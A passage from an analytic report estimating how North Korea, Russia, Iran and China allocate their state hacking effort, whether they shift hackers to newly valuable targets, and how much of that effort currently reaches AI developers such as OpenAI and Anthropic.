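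The 2026 total is far higher because of one theft. On about October 29, hackers took $6.36 billion from Binance, the largest exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea within days (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). North Korea had stolen $7.4 billion that year by October 30, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, so its other thefts in those ten months came to about $1 billion. Lee (2026) calculated in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* that the Binance theft equals 22 percent of the country's economic output in 2025.

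The regime can't spend all of the stolen money, because companies and others that control some of the currencies froze nearly $2.7 billion after the theft. But the hackers still held $2.4 billion in currencies that nobody can freeze, more than they stole in all of 2025.

These sums allow a rough estimate of what North Korea would give up by attacking an AI developer. If each of its 1,700 to 3,300 hackers in the strict sense contributed equally to the 2025 total, every hundred of them brought in $61 million to $119 million. That is six to twelve times the maximum budget of a standard state operation (OC4), which needs about a hundred people. At the 2026 total, the same calculation gives $224 million to $435 million.

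The average is misleading because a few thefts bring in most of the money. TRM Labs counts 100 incidents since 2017, and five of them account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion total. The regime might lose almost no revenue by moving a hundred less successful hackers, but moving TraderTraitor's best people could mean missing out on another theft like the one from Bybit.

North Korea also needs the money less than it once did. *전 세계 코인 해킹 피해 89%가 북한 연관…5년간 18조원 탈취 추정* (이, 2026), an article on a South Korean news site, reports that a United Nations panel used to estimate that stolen cryptocurrency supplied half of the country's foreign-currency income. Since 2022 the country has earned an estimated $22 billion by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine. Even so, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics said in the same article that Pyongyang had every reason to go on stealing.

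Many North Korean hackers already have other work. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), prepared jointly by 11 governments, is the best public guide to who does what. The last column of this table is a judgment based on each group's usual work.

| Group | Parent organization | Standing work | Fit with stealing AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
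| TraderTraitor and CryptoCore | 110 Research Institute | Cryptocurrency theft | Skilled enough, but very costly to move |
| Temp.Hermit | 110 Research Institute | Major attacks, including those on Sony Pictures and Bangladesh's central bank | Fairly good, since its targets vary |
| Andariel | Office 970 | Defense, aerospace and nuclear secrets; some extortion | Good |
| TA408 | 63 Research Center | Secrets of aerospace, defense, engineering and drug companies | Good |
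| Kimsuky | 63 Research Center | Spying on officials, journalists and foreign policy experts | Poor |
| Konni | 63 Research Center | Spying on Russian officials; some theft | Poor |
| APT37 | Ministry of State Security | Spying on defectors, human rights groups and the South Korean government | Poor |

All but the last of these groups belonged to the Reconnaissance General Bureau when the governments compiled their information. North Korea has since reorganized the bureau. North Korea first referred to a "General Reconnaissance Information Bureau" in September 2025, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea presumed to expand spy agency by bolstering intelligence capability* (2025). A source inside the country told Daily NK, a news site, that the new agency combines hacking with satellites, intercepted signals and human spies. The organizations in the table may therefore have new names or chiefs.

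Andariel and TA408 are the most obvious candidates for an attack on an AI developer because they already steal technical secrets from companies. If they took on that work, the regime would get less of the missile and nuclear information they now collect. A stolen AI model might help North Korean engineers or hackers, but it wouldn't directly pay for a missile or supply the design of one. Stealing models therefore fits North Korea's existing mandates less closely than it fits China's.

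Kim Jong-un could change the mandates quickly. One of the 11 governments believes he probably has a direct line to the hacking units for important operations, and in early 2025 he reportedly ordered a new hacking research center himself. So bureaucratic resistance, which might slow a transfer of staff in China, would probably matter little in North Korea.

### Russia

Russia has no central cyber command that could weigh one service's targets against another's. The GRU, the FSB and the SVR compete for money, staff and influence, according to *Russian Cyber Units*. The SVR could attack an AI developer without asking the GRU, but it would probably have to use its own people. All three services might also go after the same company, in which case Russia would spend up to three times the effort on one model.

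The SVR is the best fit because it collects foreign intelligence, tries to stay hidden inside networks for a long time and is highly skilled technically. Reports have linked it to spying on COVID-19 vaccine research and to the theft of tools from FireEye, an American security company. Both operations sought valuable technical knowledge, so an AI model would hardly be a new kind of target. Reports also link the SVR to the SolarWinds attack, which compromised many US government agencies. An operation against an AI developer would compete with this political espionage for patient, skilled operators.

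Political espionage has not become less important to Moscow. In March 2026 the FBI warned that Russian intelligence services were targeting accounts on commercial messaging apps. Foreign officials' messages can reveal what their governments are planning this week, which a stolen AI model cannot. But no Russian company has built a model as good as the leading American ones, so the services might also value a stolen American model highly.

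The GRU's hackers have different skills and more urgent work. Unit 74455 carried out the NotPetya attack of June 2017, which began in Ukraine and damaged businesses around the world. The war in Ukraine has given the GRU more work since 2022. A specialist in disabling power grids could learn to steal from an AI company, but the army would lose that specialist's help in the meantime. Unit 26165, which broke into Democratic Party organizations in 2016, would need less retraining.

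The FSB has to protect Russia from foreign hackers and monitor domestic ones, so it can't assign all its people to target foreign companies. One of its teams concentrates on energy companies and mostly does reconnaissance. That team is used to targeting large foreign corporations and could probably switch to an AI developer, although Russia would then know less about networks it might later want to sabotage.

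Some of the capacity isn't really available to the state. *Russian Cyber Units* notes that corrupt officers carry out cyberattacks for personal profit. An officer who sells stolen data on the side might want to get hold of an AI model, but his government might never see it.

### Iran

Iran's hackers work above all to keep the regime in power. They watch political opponents, religious minorities and Kurdish, Arab and Baluchi separatists, and pursue exiles in Europe and North America. Recorded Future's *Despite Infighting and Volatility, Iran Maintains Aggressive Cyber Operations Structure* describes these tasks around the start of 2020. The intelligence ministry, the Revolutionary Guards and the cyber police all hunt domestic opponents, although the cyber police are supposed to fight ordinary crime.

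This overlap wastes effort. Iranian media have counted at least 16 bodies that do intelligence work. A council is supposed to coordinate them, but the rivalry between the ministry and the Guards has reportedly led to purges and sabotage. According to one Iranian hacker in exile, the Guards deliberately leaked information about the ministry's hackers to damage its reputation. If his story is true, some of Iran's hacking capacity has gone into weakening the rest, but Recorded Future couldn't confirm it.

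Abroad, Iran spies on officials in the West and the Middle East and sometimes destroys computers. Its Gulf targets have included organizations in Bahrain. In December 2018 a destructive attack hit Saipem, an Italian oil services company. Recorded Future attributes it to hackers who were probably working for Iran or acting in sympathy with it. Israel is also a long-standing enemy, and hackers on Iran's side mobilized against it as soon as the air strikes of June 2025 began. In April 2026 the FBI and other US agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers were attacking industrial equipment across American infrastructure.

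Stealing AI models fits one existing mandate. Iran's defense ministry wants foreign military technology, including software, and hackers also serve universities and research organizations connected to the ministry. A team that already steals weapons designs could try to steal a model for the same customers.

That team would have to compete for resources with people fighting for the regime's survival. During large protests or a war with Israel, a commander would be unlikely to give up skilled hackers for a project that might help Iranian engineers in a year. In quieter periods, he could spare a few more. Hackers who send malicious apps to dissidents would be easier to spare, but they are less likely to be able to break into a leading AI company.

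### Why incident counts are a poor guide to effort

Of the four programs, North Korea's has the most detailed public breakdown. Recorded Future's *North Korea’s Cyber Strategy* (2023) collected 273 attacks that governments, security companies and others had attributed to the country between July 2009 and May 2023. Of the attacks with a known purpose, 71.5 percent were espionage, most of the rest were theft, and few were meant to disrupt or destroy. South Korea accounted for 65.7 percent of the attacks with a known target country, and the United States for 8.5 percent.

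The division of labor looks different when measured by staff rather than by attacks. Kimsuky, which spies on officials and experts, was responsible for 37.7 percent of the 273 attacks. Andariel and APT38 (another name for Bluenoroff, which steals money) appeared least often. Yet the US Army estimated in 2020 that both were large groups, with Bluenoroff having 52 percent of their combined members. The 11 governments also think that the 110 Research Institute, which does much of the stealing, probably has more hackers than any other part of the bureau.

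A reasonable guess is that theft takes between a quarter and a half of North Korea's hacking effort. The lower figure is based on the incident counts. The upper one is based on the Army's estimate and is probably too high, because that estimate leaves out Kimsuky and other spies.

Incident counts mislead partly because they give a tiny operation the same weight as a huge one. Suppose half of a program's 200 hackers spend a year on one well-defended company, while the other half run 50 small email campaigns. Someone who detected everything would count 51 incidents, and the large operation would be about 2 percent of the incidents but half of the effort.

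The amount stolen isn't a good substitute. Chainalysis found that North Korea took a record sum in 2025 even though it attacked much less often than before. The hackers may have put the effort of many small thefts into a few large ones, or they may have been lucky with Bybit. We can't tell which from the number of thefts or the amount stolen.

Outsiders also notice some kinds of hacking far more than others. Binance couldn't have overlooked the loss of $6.36 billion, and anyone can follow stolen cryptocurrency from one account to the next. A ministry whose documents have been copied still has them and may never find out. If a program ran 100 spying operations and 20 thefts, and outsiders learned of every theft but only a quarter of the spying, theft would appear to be 44 percent of its operations (20 of 45) when it was really 17 percent (20 of 120).

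Other biases in Recorded Future's data push in the opposite direction. Kimsuky writes to many journalists and researchers, some of whom report it, and security companies publish a great deal about the group. Recorded Future thinks this explains much of the jump in attacks in 2022. It also believes the true number of attacks is several times higher than 273. Group names are also imprecise. "Lazarus", for instance, covers several teams with different targets, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.

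The answer can change completely depending on what counts as an incident. In early 2021, hackers with ties to the MSS broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers, and other hackers soon followed. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites estimates of at least 30,000 victims in the United States and up to 250,000 worldwide. A database could record this as one incident or as many thousands. Volt Typhoon could also be counted as one campaign or as hundreds of intrusions.

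Any estimate of how China, Russia or Iran divides its hacking effort is a guess. In China, espionage very probably takes well over half of the effort, because the MSS, the police's contractors and even the PLA's reconnaissance units all spend their peacetime on it. Preparing for war must take a smaller share, though it employs some of the most capable people. Sabotage probably takes a larger share in Russia than in China, given the GRU's record and the war in Ukraine. In Iran, surveillance of opponents may well take more people than anything aimed at a foreign government.

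Attacks on AI developers would be especially easy to undercount, because a company whose model weights have been copied still has a working model, and its customers wouldn't notice anything.

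## Have states moved hackers when a target became more valuable?

Vaccine makers' research files became far more valuable in early 2020, as did Ukrainian officials' email in 2022. Such events are the closest thing to an experiment on how hacking programs use their capacity. If a state reallocates hackers to the more valuable target, attacks on it should rise and attacks on something else should fall. If the state expands its program instead, attacks on other targets don't have to fall. An apparent change can also be relabeling, in which the same people keep doing much the same work but outsiders mistake them for a new team or effort.

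Nearly all the numbers are security companies' counts of detected attacks, which are only a rough guide to the effort behind them.

### China and the 2015 agreement

In the oldest of these cases, the target became less attractive. On September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal intellectual property for economic advantage. If China kept the promise, some of its hackers would have had time for other targets.

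FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It counted 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story, reported that break-ins by such groups had fallen by 90 percent in two years and presented the drop as a sign that China was keeping its word.

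The timing doesn't fit that explanation well, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye saw a further dip just before Xi's visit to Washington, perhaps because Chinese officials wanted to avoid a scandal around the visit.

FireEye gives several other causes for the drop in break-ins. Mandiant had exposed the Shanghai unit in 2013, and in May 2014 the United States charged five PLA officers, its first such case against a foreign government's personnel. The date of those charges fits the drop best. Xi's reorganization of the military probably mattered less at first, because he didn't put the PLA's hackers under the new Strategic Support Force until December 31, 2015. His anti-corruption campaign, which had started earlier, targeted officials who used state resources for their own ends. If some of the earlier theft was moonlighting, stopping it would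 have reduced the number of break-ins without freeing any hackers from state assignments.

American companies apparently suffered fewer break-ins, but so did companies in 25 other countries. If China had simply moved its hackers from the United States to Europe, FireEye should have seen European break-ins rise. One group did do something similar. It broke into several American organizations through 2014, then switched to organizations in Taiwan, India and Japan. Another group kept using the same tools to attack chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States. FireEye found no sign of a coordinated change.

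FireEye might have missed a larger move by Chinese groups toward targets in Asia. About 69 percent of the break-ins it counted were in the United States, partly because of where its customers were. It did see Chinese groups targeting governments and companies in Vietnam, Mongolia, Russia and elsewhere in 2015 and 2016, but it published no earlier figures for comparison.

The main rival explanation is that the hackers became harder to detect. At least one group replaced many of its tools after a public report exposed them in late 2014, and some of the replacements were designed to avoid detection. Another possibility, raised by the national security blog emptywheel, is that the count for recent months would rise as companies discovered old break-ins and called FireEye for help.

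Both effects are real, but they would have to be huge to explain the whole decline. If FireEye's chance of noticing a break-in had halved, a true fall of 80 percent would have looked like a fall of 90 percent. If Chinese hackers had been as active as before, that chance would have had to drop by 90 percent in two years, even though some groups hadn't changed their tools. So the real decline was very probably large, at least among the groups FireEye knew.

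Other groups may have taken over some of the work. The MSS's Hainan group, for example, allegedly broke into an American aircraft company about a month after the agreement. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

### Vaccine research in 2020

Hackers turned to COVID-19 research within months of the start of the pandemic. In July 2020 the British, American and Canadian governments accused the SVR of trying to steal vaccine research in all three countries. The same month, US prosecutors charged two Chinese men who had allegedly hacked companies for more than ten years, sometimes for the MSS and sometimes for their own profit. Prosecutors said the men had more recently looked for weaknesses in the networks of companies working on vaccines, tests and treatments. In November, Microsoft reported that one Russian and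 two North Korean groups had attacked seven companies involved in such research.

Most of these hackers had been hacking for years, so they could start attacking a vaccine company without anyone having to recruit or train them. It's harder to tell whether they attacked their other targets less. The SVR evidently didn't ease off its usual targets much, since the SolarWinds attack on US government agencies came in the same year.

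The accusations show that drug companies were targets in 2020, but they don't show how much more often hackers attacked them than in 2019. Some groups, such as North Korea's TA408, steal drug companies' secrets as part of their regular work. Without a pandemic, some of the 2020 attacks might still have happened but attracted little notice.

A Russian group that Google calls Frozenvista shows more clearly how quickly hackers can change targets. Google's *Fog of War* (2023) reports that the company first noticed the group in early 2021, when it was sending phishing emails about COVID-19 to drug companies and government organizations around the world. Phishing emails try to trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files. On April 6, 2021, the group began sending phishing emails to at least 1,966 people in Ukraine, most of them in the government or the military.

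### Russia and the war in Ukraine

Russia had begun massing troops on Ukraine's border only weeks before that April campaign, and it invaded more than ten months later, on February 24, 2022. The Russian government knew its own plans and could give its hackers new assignments long before outsiders understood why. Measuring Russia's response from the day of the invasion would therefore suggest that its hackers had moved before the target became more valuable.

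Google found that Russian phishing attempts against users in Ukraine rose by 250 percent from 2020 to 2022, while attempts against users in NATO countries rose by more than 300 percent. So Russia didn't reduce its phishing against NATO countries while it was concentrating on Ukraine. Google didn't publish the 2020 totals, so the percentages don't show which group received more of the additional attempts.

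It isn't clear who was responsible for the NATO increase. Google attributes it mainly to Pushcha, a Belarusian government group that works closely with Russia. But in a chart in the same report, Pushcha accounts for only 15.5 percent of the targets in NATO countries, while Fancy Bear, a GRU group, accounts for 77.5 percent. If the chart covers 2022 alone and measures the same thing as the 300 percent figure, Pushcha caused at most about a fifth of the increase. However, the chart has no dates and may include September and October 2021, when Fancy Bear sent phishing emails to over 14,000 people in 11 days.

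If the Belarusians did most of the extra work, Russia benefited from an ally's hackers and didn't need to reassign its own. If the GRU did it, the service increased its attacks on Ukraine and on NATO countries at the same time. That may not have needed many people, because a single campaign can reach thousands of inboxes.

Google reports that Fancy Bear and Sandworm, the two main GRU hacking groups, intensified their existing attacks on Ukraine. Coldriver, which usually targeted NATO countries, began to attack Ukrainian officials and defense contractors as well. In March 2022 Google saw it target several European militaries for the first time. But Coldriver also kept going after American think tanks, and that summer it leaked emails from prominent British supporters of Brexit and targeted three US nuclear research laboratories. It is therefore hard to tell which targets, if any, Coldriver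 gave up to take on the new ones. The FSB group Turla kept its focus on NATO countries.

The lack of central control may explain why so little of Russia's hacking outside Ukraine fell. In *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power*, Sherman (2025) argues that Putin doesn't direct all Russian hacking and that many hackers develop capabilities on their own initiative and sell them to the state. An agency that wants to impress the Kremlin during a war has much more reason to add Ukrainian targets than to report that it has stopped spying on Germany.

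Sabotage provides the clearest evidence of an opportunity cost. Mandiant saw more destructive cyberattacks in Ukraine in the first four months of 2022 than in the previous eight years. Many of them used access that Russian hackers had gained months earlier. When the victims repaired their systems, the hackers often lost that access and could no longer spy on them. The attacks then became less frequent and less coordinated. Mandiant thought the GRU was trying to balance spying, keeping access and causing disruption, and couldn't always do all three in the same network.

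Russia could do little to replace the lost access quickly, since breaking into a ministry's network might take months. Sandworm did use hackers for hire to get into some targets, which would have saved its own operators time.

Many experts had expected the sabotage to spread beyond Ukraine, but in 2022 it largely didn't. The GRU's saboteurs may have been too busy, but Russia also had good reason to avoid a direct clash with NATO, and we can't tell from the lack of attacks which mattered more. ESET (2026), a Slovak security company, reports that such attacks were still rare years later, although it attributes the destruction of data at a Polish energy company in December 2025 to Sandworm with medium confidence.

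NATO countries haven't had much relief from espionage since then either. *Russian bears in cyberspace*, an assessment by Estonia's cybersecurity authority (RIA), calls them persistent targets. It also describes a Russian group called Laundry Bear, which became known in 2025 but had been attacking Western governments and defense companies since 2024. Dutch intelligence considers the group very likely state-sponsored, but RIA lists its parent organization as unknown. Laundry Bear may be a new team, or an existing one that changed its tools and was given a new name by the people who track it.

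The war also changed whom some Chinese groups targeted. Curious Gorge, which Google attributes to the PLA, had long targeted Russia and Mongolia. It shifted to Ukrainian government organizations, but by May 2022 Google had found it inside several Russian defense companies too, so any drop in its attacks on Russia was brief. It may have targeted Mongolia less, since Google doesn't mention Mongolia among its later targets. Another Chinese group, which had mostly worked in Southeast Asia, added European governments as targets. Google calls this both an expansion and a shift, and doesn't make clear whether the group did less in Southeast Asia.

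### A sabotage unit that started hacking

Frozenvista's later history shows where some of Russia's additional hackers came from. In January 2022, weeks before the invasion, hackers attacked Ukrainian government organizations with destructive software called WhisperGate. Mandiant attributes the attack to Frozenvista, and The Cipher Brief reports that the FBI traced WhisperGate to GRU Unit 29155, so Frozenvista and the unit are apparently the same team or closely connected.

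Unit 29155 dates from 1963 and had a reputation for violence. Investigators have linked it to the poisoning of the defector Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, explosions at Czech arms warehouses and an attempted coup in Montenegro. US and British officials say it began recruiting people with technical skills for a hacking team around 2020. One of its alleged hackers, Amin Stigal, was born in 2002. US prosecutors also charged five GRU officers and accused the team of probing computers in 26 NATO countries in 2021 and 2022. The charges don't state the team's size, but a few people could have done that much probing.

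This is the best example of expansion from outside the existing hacking workforce. If Frozenvista was the unit's team, it went from recruitment to its first known campaign in about a year, and to a destructive attack in Ukraine in about two. Both intervals are rough because officials date the start only to "around 2020" and the team may have worked unnoticed before Google spotted it. Microsoft didn't publicly identify the WhisperGate hackers as a distinct GRU group until 2023, so anyone counting Russian teams in 2021 would probably have missed this one.

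The expansion may have had little to do with any particular target. Brett Leatherman of the FBI told The Cipher Brief that Russia now finds it very difficult to place intelligence officers abroad and hide what they do. The Czech investigation alone led to the expulsion of more than 70 Russian envoys. When saboteurs can't easily travel, sabotage becomes a less valuable use of the unit's money and management attention, so the opportunity cost of hacking falls. Leatherman said all the GRU's units were shifting toward hacking because it offered large benefits at very low cost.

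It is less certain how much capacity this added to Russia as a whole. The officers who ran the new team were probably not hackers before, and the unit is still believed to carry out violence. But talented recruits might otherwise have joined Fancy Bear or the FSB, so the country probably gained somewhat less than the unit did.

### Taiwan's chip industry in 2025

China wants to make its own advanced computer chips, and American and Taiwanese export controls have made it more urgent to learn how Taiwan makes them. Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* describes phishing campaigns that three Chinese groups ran between March and June 2025 against Taiwanese companies that design, make, package or test chips, and against investment analysts who follow them. Proofpoint, an email security company, had previously seen only occasional Chinese attacks on the industry.

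The speed is hard to measure because there was no single starting date. The United States had imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, well over two years before the spring of 2025. Two Chinese groups had also targeted Taiwanese chip companies in October and November 2024, and one of them returned in March 2025. FireEye had found Chinese groups in chip companies as early as 2012, so the industry had already been a target for at least 13 years when activity increased in the spring of 2025.

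Attacks on targets outside the chip industry apparently didn't decline. Proofpoint says Chinese groups kept up consistent attacks on governments, aerospace and defense companies, and nongovernmental organizations. The group that wrote to the investment analysts in April and May still had time to target American universities and think tanks in June.

It is unclear whether these were extra hackers. Proofpoint believes that many established Chinese groups have moved from phishing to other ways of getting in, and that new groups have taken their place. One new group made typing mistakes and used software with basic errors, which would fit inexperienced recruits. Another used a tool that Proofpoint had previously seen only an older Chinese group use. Proofpoint tracks those two groups separately because other details differ. Chinese groups often share tools, but the new group may also include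 some people from the older one.

ESET again found Chinese groups targeting Taiwan's chip industry between April and September 2026, which suggests that the increase reflected a standing priority more than a single burst of interest. But ESET and Proofpoint have different customers, so their findings can't establish a trend.

Over the same six months, Chinese groups also took on work against fraud gangs in Southeast Asia and Oceania, including operations at hotels in Palau. ESET thinks they were supporting the police. Most of the Chinese activity ESET saw was still espionage against governments. Here too, the groups added a new task without visibly dropping any existing targets.

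### Iran during the 2026 war

How much hacking a state can do depends on more than how high a priority it is. After the United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026, ESET saw Iran's best groups become less active, even though the war had given Iran more reason to hack. ESET thinks the most likely reason is that the regime had restricted the internet inside Iran, which made it harder for its own hackers to work.

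Less skilled groups moved quickly. The security company CloudSEK said that Tehran mobilized more than 60 affiliated groups within hours of the first strikes, according to Alhurra's *Inside Iran's Cyber War Machine*. Many of these groups already existed and had mobilized in the June 2025 war, which would help explain the speed. CSIS points out that the same resources can move between Iran's official groups and its supposed activists, so 60 names may represent far fewer than 60 teams.

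ESET also saw an unusual burst of attacks on Israel that it couldn't link to any known group. At least two of the hacking teams responsible could destroy data as well as steal it. The attackers might have been new teams, foreigners helping Iran, or members of the established groups who had changed their tools or found a working connection elsewhere. In that last case, the known groups' activity would have declined less than it appeared to.

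The established groups returned between April and September. FilthyFeline and MuddyWater mostly attacked organizations in Israel, and a smaller number of American companies. ESET also noticed that FilthyFeline seems to have taken over the hacking of a mobile data company in Uzbekistan from BladedFeline, a related team. The handover resembles ordinary staff management. It may have given BladedFeline time for other work, but the Uzbek company remained a target.

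Israel's cyber chief, Yossi Karadi, said that the country had registered about 1,600 hostile incidents in June 2025 and about 4,800 in June 2026 (The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian cyberattacks on Israel have nearly tripled cyber chief says*). June 2025 was a month of war, so the rise from a peaceful month may have been larger. But the total doesn't separate difficult break-ins from simple ones. Karadi said that Israel had so far fended off the attacks on critical infrastructure, but that attackers had often wiped the systems of smaller companies that were easier to break into.

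ASIS International's *Cyberattack Activity Linked to the Middle East Increases* reports that the security company NCC Group saw attacks grow in number and geographic range and thought Iran had kept effective capabilities. NCC Group was looking mainly at activists, while the decline ESET reported was among established state groups. Both findings could be true if Iran lost some skilled work for a few weeks and gained a lot of simple work.

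The attacks outlasted the war's first phase. In June 2026, US officials expected Iran's hacking to continue despite a preliminary peace deal (DiMolfetta, *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say*, 2026). In November, the Wall Street Journal described Iran as choosing a wider range of targets and causing more physical harm (as reported in Political Wire, *Iran's New Cyber Playbook Is to Create Real-World Havoc*, 2026). By December, Iran's hackers had gone from concentrating on one manufacturer's industrial equipment to attacking several manufacturers' equipment in the United States and Britain (The Hacker News, *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems*, 2026).

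We don't know which targets the hackers attacked less. The war could have made surveillance of the regime's opponents more urgent or easier to postpone. Companies that protect Israeli factories and American water utilities would be unlikely to notice if fewer Kurdish exiles received malicious messages.

### Attention moves too

Security companies and governments look harder at a target when it becomes important. Suppose hackers attack a country 1,000 times a year and observers detect a fifth of the attacks. If the observers look harder the next year and detect two-fifths, their count doubles from 200 to 400 even though the number of attacks hasn't changed.

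Better visibility probably affected the Ukrainian figures. After the invasion, Google donated 50,000 licenses for its office software to the Ukrainian government and extended its free protection to more Ukrainian websites. Mandiant, which joined Google the same year, was also helping victims in Ukraine. The companies could therefore see more Ukrainian accounts and networks in 2022 than in 2020. That alone is unlikely to explain an increase to 3.5 times the earlier level. The rise in destructive attacks is more reliable, because a ministry notices when its computers stop working.

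A fall in observed activity can be just as misleading. If experienced Chinese groups switch from phishing to attacks on network equipment, an email security company will see less of them no matter how active they are. The security company Trellix observed a 41.4 percent drop in Chinese activity between April and September 2026. *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (Coker, 2026) reported that the drop might reflect changing priorities. Those priorities could include targets that Trellix doesn't protect.

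It is especially hard to tell when hackers have stopped attacking a target. They would probably first drop their least valuable targets, such as a provincial ministry in Mongolia or a small manufacturer, which are unlikely to pay an American security company to watch their networks. Victims who never knew they were under attack can't report that the attack has stopped. Proofpoint says that governments and defense companies were still under attack in 2025, but those are the targets hackers would be most reluctant to drop.

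The lack of visible relief is therefore good evidence that states don't abandon their most important targets, but weak evidence that they don't move hackers between targets. Settling the question would require records of staff time from before and after a change in priorities, such as a longer version of the Hainan group's diary.

### Sorting the cases

The categories overlap, and several cases belong in more than one. The last column gives the most likely explanation of each.

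| Case | How fast hacking changed | Relief for other targets | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2014 to 2016 | Decline began more than a year before the agreement | No clear shift to other countries; targets in the US and 25 other countries got relief | Real reduction, better concealment and some reallocation |
| COVID-19 research, 2020 | Within months | None visible | Existing teams added targets; some reallocation likely |
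| Russia and Ukraine, 2021 and 2022 | Within weeks of the troop buildup | None visible from phishing in NATO countries | Reallocation within some groups, plus expansion |
| Chinese groups and Ukraine, 2022 | Within months | Perhaps Mongolia; Russia only briefly | Reallocation |
| GRU Unit 29155, from about 2020 | About one year to a first campaign, two to a destructive attack | Unknown | Expansion |
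| Taiwan's chip industry, 2025 | Unclear; pressure had built for years | None visible among traditional targets | Expansion, relabeling or both |
| Iran, 2026 | Hours for affiliated groups; established groups slowed at first | Unknown | Expansion of simple attacks, with some relabeling |

How quickly a state moved depended mainly on whether it already had the hackers. An experienced team could start targeting Ukraine within weeks, whereas Unit 29155 apparently needed about a year to recruit people and begin. A state that suddenly wanted an AI model would probably reassign existing hackers first and recruit replacements later. An AI developer might then face a skilled team within weeks, and outsiders might see no decline in attacks on other targets.

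That reasoning applies best to targets that a team can attack with the skills it already has. Phishing a vaccine company is much like phishing a ministry, and most of the quick responses involved phishing or other fairly simple work. None of these cases shows a state moving a thousand experts onto one well-defended company, so they are weak evidence of how fast a state could start a top-priority operation (OC5).

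## How much state effort goes to AI developers today?

Security companies usually count attacks by industry, and they group AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic with software makers and cloud providers. The most widely quoted figure on Chinese hacking and AI therefore covers a much larger set of targets than AI developers alone. More specific evidence comes from the developers, US agencies and a criminal trial, but much of it concerns people who copied American AI technology without help from state hackers.

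### CrowdStrike's 58 percent

In a June 2026 study of attacks on the technology industry, the US security company CrowdStrike found that China-linked groups attacked technology companies more than any other sector from April 2025 to March 2026. These groups accounted for more than 58 percent of state-sponsored intrusions against technology companies, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026).

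CrowdStrike's 58 percent is China's share of state attacks on technology companies, not the share of Chinese hacking aimed at technology companies or AI developers. Suppose states broke into 100 technology companies in a year, and China-linked groups broke into 58 of them. If those groups broke into 400 organizations across all industries, technology companies were 14.5 percent of their victims. If three of the 58 were AI developers, AI developers were less than 1 percent. The 58 percent figure would be the same if 30 of the 58 were AI developers, or if none were.

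China's share can also rise without China committing more break-ins. If Russia, North Korea and other states cut their break-ins from 42 to 29 while China's stayed at 58, its share would rise to two-thirds.

Hackers have many reasons to attack a technology company. CrowdStrike lists trade secrets, AI and access to the victim's customers among them. A group that breaks into a cloud provider may be after the email of a foreign ministry that uses the provider. One campaign by the group Murky Panda affected more than 340 organizations, mostly in the United States, and only some were technology companies. With that many victims, the hackers can't have put much work into most of them.

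CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits when customers worry about them. It told The Washington Times (2026) that Chinese hackers were after "AI capabilities and intellectual property they cannot build fast enough on their own." eWeek's summary of the study says more cautiously that interest in AI appears to be one of several things driving the attacks. CrowdStrike's counts depend on who its customers are, but they deserve more trust than its explanation of the hackers' motives, because a security company can see which computers hackers entered but rarely sees their orders.

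CrowdStrike named five China-linked groups that attacked technology companies more than any other industry. If each has 100 people, about as many as the contractor i-Soon, and spends 40 percent of its time on technology companies, that work is equivalent to 200 people working full-time. If a tenth of it is aimed at AI developers, they face the equivalent of 20 full-time people. If half is, the number is 100, enough for a standard state operation (OC4). These inputs are guesses, and the five groups are only part of China's program. If the true number were 20, doubling it would raise the groups' work on technology companies by only 10 percent, which could easily go unnoticed in an industry-wide count.

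Some state hacking may reach AI developers even when the hackers didn't target them specifically. According to CrowdStrike, a North Korean group tampered with a software component that programmers download about 100 million times a week, and some programmers at AI companies may use it. Criminals also offered to sell access to 277 technology companies, nearly 30 percent more than a year earlier. A state that buys such access saves its own operators some work, but it can choose only from the companies on offer.

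### Attempts on AI companies

The clearest public case of suspected state hackers targeting an AI developer was small. In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that a group it called SweetSpecter and suspected of working from China had sent phishing emails to its employees. OpenAI said the attempt failed and that its defenses had kept the emails out of employees' work inboxes. In May of that year, the security company Proofpoint had described what appears to be the same campaign, with fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to a single leading American AI organization.

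One operator could probably have prepared ten such emails in a few days or weeks. That would put SweetSpecter's known work against OpenAI near the bottom of RAND's scale. The group may have put more effort into parts of the operation that nobody saw. Neither company showed that a government had ordered the operation.

AI developers seem to expect much more. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing for foreign spies, with OpenAI reportedly recruiting from the CIA. The head of Strider said that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries, but his company sells intelligence on such threats and has an obvious interest in saying so. The hiring is better evidence of concern because it costs the developers money, though they may be preparing for attacks that haven't happened yet.

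*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), described Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking capabilities. Chen didn't accuse anyone of using them against China. His ministry now has reason to steal such a model, both to use it in its own operations and to study what it might do to Chinese networks. But Chen was writing in a Chinese regulator's journal, where a warning about foreign technology also helps to justify more spending on security at home. Martin's article doesn't show that he ordered any theft.

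However much effort the MSS puts into AI developers, Chinese hackers haven't visibly neglected governments as a result. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) summarizes a December 4 New York Times story about suspected break-ins at several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The hackers allegedly used an AI tool to attack several organizations at once.

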